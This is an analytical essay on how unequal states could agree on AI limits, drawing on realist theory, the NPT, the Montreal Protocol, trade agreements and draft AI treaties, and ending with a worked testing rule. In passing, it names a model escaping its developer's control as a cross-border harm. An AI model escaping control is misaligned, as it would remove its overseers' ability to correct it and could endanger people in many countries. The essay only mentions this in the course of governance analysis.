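The game assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist of the realist school, rejected this assumption in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that states also fear a partner's larger gain, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap worries it. If B gets 1 while A gets 4, B's utility is 1 − 3k. B will reject the agreement if k is above one third, even though it would gain from it. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between long-standing allies.

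Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this fear matters most in a world of two states and fades quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose there are ten equal states, and two of them, A and B, can make a deal that gives A one unit and B two. By accepting, A falls one unit behind B but moves one unit ahead of each of the other eight. If A refused, B might make the deal with one of those eight, and A would fall behind both. A state that worries about its relative position may therefore have reason to cooperate.

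Snidal's argument should reassure countries such as Japan or Brazil, which have many others to compare themselves with. It should reassure the United States and China less, because each sees the other as its main competitor in AI. If either were losing ground to the other, it would take little comfort from gaining on eight countries that have hardly any compute.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked when a state that wants only absolute gains would behave as if it cared about relative ones. In his model, a state that gains more in the first period can use its advantage to attack in the second. Unequal gains are therefore dangerous, and cooperation breaks down, when the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option. When those losses are too high, states can accept unequal gains because no state can use them to threaten another.

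Whether China could accept the United States gaining more from AI seems to depend on what the advantage can do. China could tolerate a larger American gain if a better model mainly means higher profits, but even a small gap would be alarming if that model could disable an opponent's defences.

### Military use, catching up and access

Governments with equal compute could still want different things from it. A general-purpose model that writes a company's software can also search an enemy's networks for weaknesses, so an army may want it too. A limit on training therefore restricts military power whether or not its text mentions weapons. A country with a hostile neighbour gives up more by accepting the limit than one without enemies, and is more likely to insist on an exemption for national security. But the exemption would let any government avoid the limit by putting its largest training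 run under its defence ministry.

Countries that are behind want to catch up, so the design of a rule matters to them. A cap on the size of a training run stops the leader and lets others approach the same level, while a freeze on new chips would hold everyone where they were. In *America and China*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months and has about seven times China's compute. On that estimate, a cap fixed at the American frontier could end the American lead in models within a year, while a freeze would preserve the American lead in chips indefinitely. Both rules would apply equally to everyone, but the two governments would rank them in opposite orders.

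Catching up also depends on what the leader allows. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips has already had an effect. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

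In the unequal game, such measures lower the weak party's outside option, which makes it more willing to keep an agreement. They also show the weak party that the strong party can worsen its position at any time, which makes it harder to build a relationship that relies on trust. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions give Beijing another incentive to develop its own advanced chips. Those chips would eventually improve China's outside option, though perhaps not soon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

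Countries also have an interest in access to finished models, which matters more to most of them than the right to train. Chinese developers want this access partly for distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking distillation, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

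A ban on distillation, like a cap on training, would be general in form. Unlike the cap, it would mainly restrain developers that are behind, since a developer in the lead has no better model to copy. Washington could easily favour the ban and oppose the cap, and Beijing could do the reverse.

### A danger that everyone shares

These differences might matter little if the danger were great enough. A catastrophe that ruined every country would harm the United States far more than a larger share of the chips could help it. On this view, governments should compare the agreement with the disaster it prevents and stop worrying about who gains most.

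The unequal game shows how strong this reply is. Take the strong party with an outside option of 3, for which no degree of patience was enough. Suppose that a race without limits brings a chance d in each round of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0 from then on, and that the cap removes this danger. After a breach, a later round takes place only if the catastrophe hasn't happened, so its weight falls from w to w(1 − d). Cheating is now worth

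8 + 3w(1 − d)/[1 − w(1 − d)].

With w at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30. Cheating is worth about 32.5 if d is 1 per cent and about 25.7 if d is 5 per cent. Cheating and cooperation are worth the same when d is a little over 2 per cent. A fairly small shared danger can therefore make the strong party cooperate without making the shares more equal.

If the forbidden run might itself cause the catastrophe, T falls as well. Once T is lower than R, neither party wants to cheat on a complying partner. This is the assurance problem Martin described, and the parties then mainly need reliable information about each other.

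The same calculation shows why disagreement about the danger is so damaging. If Washington put d at 1 per cent and Beijing put it at 5, they would reach opposite conclusions about the same cap. No test can yet show which figure is closer to the truth. Governments may find it easier to believe the estimate that suits them, so the country with most to gain from a race might well be the hardest to convince. And if training runs below the cap can produce dangerous models, the parties make the sacrifice but still face much of the risk.

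Whether AI risk is indivisible depends partly on the type of harm. An engineered disease or a model that escaped its developer's control could cross borders, whereas a faulty model that wrongly cut off welfare payments in one country would harm only that country. Military advantage divides the parties because one side gains it at the other's expense.

Even a harm that crosses borders gives each government an incomplete reason to prevent it. The profits from a risky training run go mainly to one country, while much of the expected damage falls on others. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will therefore accept more risk than the world would choose. Ruggie's indivisibility requires it to count other countries' losses too. An American government would meet that standard if it held back a run that was profitable and safe enough for Americans because the run might harm Indonesians.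 The calculation with d gives it no reason to do so, since that calculation relies entirely on the strong party's fear of harm to itself.

### Unequal power after 1945

Ruggie's history offers another reply. The United States was far stronger than its partners after the Second World War, and multilateral arrangements multiplied. The theory of hegemonic stability attributed this to dominance itself, holding that a dominant power will want to organize the world. Ruggie thought that was right only up to a point. He concluded that it mattered that the dominant power was American, because others would have organized the world differently. A victorious Nazi Germany would have extended its discriminatory trade pacts. The Soviet Union would presumably have governed through a restored Comintern. Even Britain would have kept its colonies longer and held on to trade preferences within its empire.

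Ruggie traced the American choice of multilateralism to domestic politics. Drawing on work by Anne-Marie Burley, he argued that officials wanted an international order compatible with the New Deal reforms of the 1930s and built it with legal and administrative methods they had already tried at home. In security, President Franklin Roosevelt had to deal with isolationists, who believed European states kept dragging the country into war. They would not have accepted alliances with those states, but a permanent multilateral framework offered a way to change how international politics worked. The United States later turned down several European requests for bilateral alliances before it joined NATO.

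NATO is the strongest precedent for one-sided obligations. Norway could not protect the United States as the United States protected Norway, and nobody expected it to. The allies still adopted a general rule that an attack on one would be treated as an attack on all, and that rule has remained in force since the Soviet Union collapsed.

A dominant state can abandon a multilateral rule more easily than its partners can, because it has many more unilateral and bilateral options, so its partners need a reason to trust its promise to follow the rule. Ruggie reports Peter Cowhey's argument that other states trusted the United States because of features of its government that people usually blame for making its foreign policy clumsy. Elections pull policy towards the median voter, the division of powers makes basic policies hard to reverse, and foreigners can see into the political process and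 even influence it. Ruggie called the thesis provocative and said it deserved more study.

By Cowhey's standard, American promises on AI have been weak so far. A new administration dropped the three chip tiers, and the White House Accord has no legal force. By Cowhey's reasoning, a limit in a statute, or in a treaty with the Senate's consent, would be stronger because a president could not drop it so easily. Publishing the standards by which the government tests models would also make its promises stronger. China has no comparable division of powers, so its promises would have to depend more on inspection.

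Trade after 1945 is also an imperfect precedent for AI because open markets suited the United States, then the strongest exporter. American officials disliked the Nazi trade system partly because it shut out American exports. A training cap, by contrast, would hold back the industry in which the United States leads. NATO is a better comparison because its guarantee could have drawn the United States into a war, but the alliance served to contain a rival, whereas a training cap would need a rival as a member.

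Ruggie also suggested that a strong state has reason to prefer general rules because they should adapt better to shifts in power. A threshold that applies to everyone still makes sense if China overtakes the United States, whereas a deal based on today's shares of compute would need renegotiating. A leading state that expects to decline should find this attractive, but the American share of new compute has been rising, so Washington may not yet see much need for this protection.

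### States that can go it alone

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber challenged the assumption that states join an institution because it leaves them better off than before. He argued that powerful states can often proceed without the others, which removes the status quo that the others preferred. The others then join because staying out has become worse than joining. In his account of the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, Mexico's leaders would have been content with the status quo, but once the United States and Canada had made their own agreement, Mexico stood to lose trade and investment if it stayed out.

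Suppose a weak country has a payoff of 3 before a strong country acts. The strong country then forms a club, which leaves outsiders with 1 and gives new members 2. The weak country joins because 2 is more than 1, but it is worse off than before the club formed. An observer who compares members only with outsiders will call this mutual benefit. The gains of 4, 1 and 1 are ambiguous in the same way, because they rest on the assumption that "no agreement" means the status quo.

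On Gruber's argument, weaker states may have accepted American rules after the war because the United States would have gone ahead with or without them, so their membership does not prove that they expected benefits to even out. In AI, Washington could supply chips only to countries that adopted its testing standard. Many would probably comply, but even a perfectly general standard adopted this way would be little evidence of reciprocity.

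The power to act alone is less useful for spreading restraint. If the United States stopped its own largest training runs to set an example, China would be under no pressure to follow and could use the time to catch up. To get other countries to hold back too, Washington would have to combine its restraint with control over chips, and they would then be responding to the control rather than to the US example.

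Those who rely on diffuse reciprocity therefore have to show, using estimates the US government accepts, that the United States would do better under a cap than alone. This includes showing how much danger the cap would remove that American safeguards could not. They would also have to identify what the United States could later expect in return, and from whom, because shared fear of a catastrophe can sustain an agreement without diffuse reciprocity.

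Sceptics who follow Gruber have to show that the United States could manage alone. A large share of the world's chips does not prove this, because Wang's figure of six to nine months is a short lead and a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans whoever was ahead. To apply Gruber's argument in full, sceptics would also need evidence that the weaker members preferred the situation before the rule existed, such as statements or offers their governments made before Washington acted.

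## Agreements designed for unequal parties

Negotiators in other fields have also had to bring very unequal states under one rule. They often used an explicit exchange, giving money, technology, extra time or market access to states that had little reason to accept the rule for its own sake. Three such agreements, on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and trade in computers, now have decades of results, and proposals for AI borrow from them or face the same problems.

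### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

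In return, members with nuclear technology promise to share it for peaceful uses, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five members with nuclear weapons. Neither promise specifies an amount or a deadline. The states without weapons gave up the right to them as soon as they joined, and have relied on diffuse reciprocity for what they receive in exchange.

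President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal before joining in 1991. The treaty is only partly responsible for the low number, since American alliances also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb.

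The five have done less well on their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but mainly because the Cold War ended. The members' review conference in May 2026 reached no agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributed this to a deadlock over Iran and noted that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed over a single regional issue. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing disputes over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

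A member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with only three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. UN sanctions punished North Korea but didn't bring it back into the treaty. The promise of civilian nuclear technology has also been a weak incentive to join, because suppliers did not reserve it for members. For its 1974 nuclear test, India, which never joined, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries tightened their rules in response, then exempted India in 2008.

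### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires all members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person got ten extra years.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the richer members agreed to finance a fund that covers the extra cost of switching, with each contributing roughly in proportion to its UN dues. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A developing country that hasn't received adequate help can report this, and the other members may not start proceedings against it for non-compliance until they have considered the report. This part of the treaty is close to specific reciprocity,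 because one side's duties depend on the other side's payments.

The treaty banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost more trade as more countries joined. The negotiators also made sure that early members would not have to act alone. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven states, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

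Every UN member has now joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. At least one large breach has occurred. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The researchers found the breach by sampling air in other countries, but inspectors cannot detect an AI training run that way.

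Conditions in 1987 were also unusually favourable. American chemical companies hoped to sell the substitutes, and US government studies found that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans even if no other country did so. The fund has cost its donors only a few billion dollars over more than three decades. An AI developer that gives up a large training run has no comparable substitute to sell, and its government may think the loss is far more than financial.

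### The Information Technology Agreement

Twenty-nine governments agreed in Singapore in December 1996 to abolish their tariffs on computers, telephone equipment, semiconductors and the machines that make them. Under the Information Technology Agreement, these cuts benefit every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including those that keep their own tariffs.

The negotiators limited this free riding by having the agreement take effect only if governments representing about 90 per cent of world trade in these products had accepted it by 1 April 1997. The original signatories fell short, but enough others joined by the end of March. Each participant could then be confident that at most about a tenth of the trade came from countries that had conceded nothing.

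Governments gave up tariff revenue in return for cheaper equipment and new export markets, and none paid another compensation. They bargained over the list of products and the timetable, which required most tariffs to end by 2000 but gave a few developing countries until 2005 for some products. The agreement now has more than 80 participants, which account for about 97 per cent of trade in the products it covers.

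Participants also wrote the cuts into their binding WTO commitments, so a government that raises a tariff again can face a legal case and retaliation. The United States, Japan and Taiwan won such a case in 2010 over European duties on flat screens and other products. Enforcement has since weakened. WTO panels ruled in 2023 that India's tariffs on mobile phones and other goods broke its commitments, but India appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020.

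Copying the 90 per cent rule would be risky in AI. A country that keeps its tariff on computers does little harm to the others, who still trade freely with each other, but a country that trains a dangerous model could harm all of them, however small its share of the world's compute. China has only about a tenth of that compute, so an AI agreement with the same 90 per cent threshold could conceivably start without China.

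### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval.

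Members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to monitoring. This limit complements the draft's compute thresholds, because 16 such chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Members would also ban some research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a cap on compute alone would gradually stop working.

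These limits apply to all members, but only some members control them. The draft names the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus and can amend the treaty. Other members can recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. Inspectors from both countries must approve each run above the lower threshold, wherever it takes place. An inspection of a suspected secret site also needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services and access to all the data that the treaty's technical staff collect.

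The explicit exchange is over chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and non-members would normally get none. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's approval, even between members, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council's members, at first the United States and China, would pay the regular budget.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Afterwards it would remain subject to "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. This is a much stronger deterrent than North Korea faced when it left the NPT. But deterring the United States or China this way would mean threatening war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which officials from both countries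 install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could shut down the other's.

The most obvious objection is that neither government would agree. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will did not exist in 2025. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should create it once leaders understand the danger, and that governments could begin with easier steps such as communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, so the staged plan looks a little more realistic. But the later stages still depend on both governments coming to share Scher and colleagues' view of the risk, which a treaty cannot bring about.

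They justify the special role of the two powers by those countries' lead in AI and by the need to change the rules quickly without consulting everyone. This may well describe what Washington and Beijing would accept. But the special role also means that a third country could comply perfectly for decades and still need American and Chinese permission to train a medium-sized model.

### Certified jurisdictions and access to markets

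Other proposals give no country a special position by name. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the common safety standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. In one version, national regulators would license every training run above 10^24 operations, the same threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs.

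Members would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. The proposal is based partly on civil aviation, where the United States can bar airlines from a country whose government doesn't meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which monitors national rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, although they concede that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

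Countries would gain market access in return for regulating their AI companies. National governments would pay for their own regulators, but a country that could not afford one could ask the international body to monitor its companies instead. A leading state would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, because its own officials would examine the companies and the international body would examine the officials. This should make the plan easier for China to accept, but it relies on each government to be honest about its own developers.

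Trager and colleagues have an ingenious answer to the sanctioning problem, in which each member would rather leave the punishing to others. They would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then need to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

This works less well if a large country leaves. The paper warns that if a few key markets left, others might follow until only the weaker, voluntary version survived, if any did. It argues in response that mandatory enforcement has worked in other fields, including parts of maritime regulation. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because no single country dominates shipping as the United States dominates AI. If the United States lost its certificate, the remaining members would have to stop buying American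 AI products, and many would probably abandon the agreement first.

A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), argues that the same dependence could help, because other states would have a powerful incentive to sign such an agreement if the United States and China both adopted it. The plan is therefore better at getting other states to join than at getting those two to join first. It also covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out models that a government builds directly for its army or intelligence services.

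### Benefits in return for restraint

The most direct way to compensate countries for holding back is to give them a share of what AI produces. A leading state might offer money, computing power for medical research, or monitored access to its models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats such benefits as an incentive for states behind the frontier, and reports the argument that leading states might also gain customers by sharing.

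The general part of this design is the restraint that recipients accept, which could range from reporting their chip clusters to giving up a frontier programme. The leader pays for the benefit, and the amount is open to bargaining. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests running development funds through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks. A common fund with published criteria would be closer to Ruggie's definition than a series of separate offers from Washington, which could come to resemble the Gulf chip deals.

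The country that accepts restraints may also be the one that pays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost any remote work, and China threatens war unless development slows. The two governments agree to restrain and monitor mainly the United States, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth. In return, the United States would get peace, which makes the arrangement look more like a settlement under threat than a reward for China's restraint.

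Benefits must also be revocable to deter exit. A leader that offers access over the internet can end it quickly, but it can't recover model weights it has handed over or money already spent. Revocability worries the recipient, which may dismantle a programme that took years to build in exchange for access that the leader can end at any time.

The main objection to benefit-sharing is therefore that the leader's promise may not be credible. If the leader gains an overwhelming advantage, it might stop sharing the benefits because nobody could punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make credible promises about its use of powerful AI. One idea is for the specifications that models follow to require respect for other states' sovereignty, so that the promise would not depend entirely on the goodwill of the government using them. But the paper acknowledges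 that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also warns that a reliable way to make such commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States into making them.

Voters in the leading state may also object to paying people abroad who gave up little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives two reasons to share the benefits of AI. Sharing is fair, because everyone bears some of the risk from AI development. It is also prudent, because misuse of AI in a poor country could threaten rich ones, just as a biological accident there could. A finance ministry would probably find the second reason more persuasive, and it supports paying for security and competent regulators first.

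### Duties by class and duties by name

All these designs except the tariff agreement give some parties a special position. Whether they meet Ruggie's definition depends on how the agreement defines those parties. A duty based on a measurable threshold, such as the size of a training run, meets it if the duty applies to any party that crosses the threshold, but a duty that depends on a country's identity fails the condition about interests.

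| Provision | What determines a party's position | Can the position change? |
|---|---|---|
| The right to nuclear weapons under the NPT | Having exploded a device before 1967 | No |
| Extra time under the Montreal Protocol | Being a developing country with low consumption per person | Yes |
| Training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft | The size of the run | Yes |
| Control of the Council in the same draft | Being the United States or China | Only if both agree to add a member |
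| Places on a certification body's board, one option in Trager and colleagues | Having one of the most advanced AI industries | Yes |

A treaty can single out countries without naming them, as the NPT does. It defines the privileged class by what states had done before a cut-off date, and that date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no other state could ever join. An AI treaty would do the same if it permitted training runs above 10^26 operations only in countries where a developer had completed one before 2026. A future cut-off date would leave the class open for a while, but developers would rush to finish a large run before the deadline.

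The idea for board seats comes from the IAEA, which reserves ten places for the members most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. If India's AI industry overtook Britain's, India would get the seat without an amendment. Grouping countries by a measurement can still involve some discretion. The Montreal Protocol doesn't define a developing country, so its members had to agree on a list, though every country on it had the same limit on consumption.

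Governments may sometimes accept an agreement that gives privileges to named states in order to get powerful states to join. Trager and colleagues note that important states may stay out of an organization that gives them no extra influence. But a privilege given to a named state outlasts the situation that made it necessary. The NPT still recognizes the same five nuclear-weapon states after more than half a century, and the complaint that they haven't kept their promises is much harder to settle because the other members can never change places with them.

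### A testing rule in detail

Suppose governments adopt the rule described at the start, which requires outside tests before very large training runs, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a testing period of four weeks. The rule covers companies and governments, including defence ministries. The remaining terms have to accommodate countries as different as the United States and Kenya.

If the rule took effect once states with 75 per cent of the world's AI compute had ratified it, the United States, which has 72 per cent, could bring it into force with a few allies and without China. American developers would then have to wait for tests while their main competitors did not. A threshold of 80 per cent has the same weakness, since the United States would need only 8 more percentage points from other countries.

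A better trigger would be participation by states that together hold 80 per cent of compute, including every state with more than 5 per cent. On present figures, the states above 5 per cent are probably the United States and China. The text would not name them, so India would also count if its share rose above 5 per cent. The drawback is that any state above 5 per cent could block the rule by staying out. The NPT's negotiators accepted a similar risk by requiring ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus 40 other states.

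Kenya would rarely if ever need a test. Its main duties would be to declare its large chip clusters and to prevent foreign developers from using its territory for untested runs. Developers could finance a fund for such countries through a fee on each tested run. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 5×10^26 operations takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 5 per cent fee on twenty such runs a year would raise about $700 million annually.

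The fund needs a measurable eligibility condition, such as fewer than 100 H100-equivalents per million inhabitants. China has roughly 1,400 per million and the United States about 40,000, so neither would qualify. But if the ceiling were 2,000, China would qualify. Countries would get each year's payment after submitting that year's declarations.

Some of the money should pay for regulators. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific forums, and concluded that these bodies rely on capacity-building rather than punitive sanctions for enforcement. That approach suits a country that missed a hidden cluster because it has no inspectors, but it wouldn't stop a rich government that has decided to cheat.

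A panel with no members from the accused or accusing state would have 30 days to decide whether a developer had started an untested run. If the panel found that it had, every member would stop supplying chips and chip-making machines to the accused state, whichever state that was, until the developer stopped the run and passed the tests.

Other countries could in theory do this even to the United States. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But Taiwan depends on American military support and would be very reluctant to cut off American companies.

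It would help to collect part of the penalty in advance. Each state whose developers train above the threshold could deposit a bond in a third country and lose it after a breach. In the unequal game, with payoffs of 8, 3 and 2, the strong party had to give the next round a weight of at least 0.83. A bond of F that it loses at once reduces the gain from cheating to 8 − F, and the condition becomes

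w ≥ (5 − F)/(6 − F).

A bond of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.75, and a bond of 4 lowers it to 0.5. If the strong party could do as well alone as inside the agreement, no amount of patience would remove the gain from cheating, but a bond of at least 5 would. The bond fails if the strong party expects a lasting lead worth far more than the deposit, and a government would be unlikely to hand over a deposit large enough to match that lead.

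Members can leave an agreement quickly if the notice period for withdrawal is short, but a long period may trap them while an outsider overtakes them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months for a cap on training, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months. The longer period is acceptable for a testing rule because members may keep training while they wait to leave. The bond would stay on deposit until the period ended, so a state could not avoid the penalty by withdrawing on the day of a breach.

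The threshold will also need to change. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare for that date, so a rule that lapsed after five years might be followed by a burst of very large runs. Members could instead review the threshold every two years. They could adapt the Montreal Protocol's voting rule for tightening its limits, which requires approval by two thirds of the members, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the richer ones. For AI, the two groups could be states that have hosted a tested run in the past two years and states that have not.

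The finished rule combines both kinds of reciprocity:

| Part of the rule | What a party gives and expects | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | It accepts the duty only when enough others do so at the same time | Specific |
| Payments from the fund | It declares its clusters and receives that year's money | Specific |
| Supply of chips | It complies and can continue to buy | Specific |
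| Waiting for tests | It accepts a delay now and expects others to accept theirs later | Diffuse |
| Changes to the threshold | It accepts a vote it has lost and expects to win others | Diffuse |
| Joining in penalties | It bears a cost for a breach that may not have harmed it and expects the same support | Diffuse |

Members would rely mainly on the specific parts in the early years, when they have little experience of one another. The rule stays just as general, because the payments and penalties follow published terms that apply to any state in the same position.

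American developers would wait for tests most often because they carry out most of the largest runs. But each wait lasts four weeks, and if Chinese developers wait just as long for their own runs, the American lead of six to nine months need not shrink. A developer that skipped the tests would gain about a month, which is much less tempting than what it could gain by ignoring a cap. The harder case is a developer that fails the tests and cannot quickly correct the problem. For that developer the rule becomes a ban of unknown length, which its government would have to enforce while rivals went on training.
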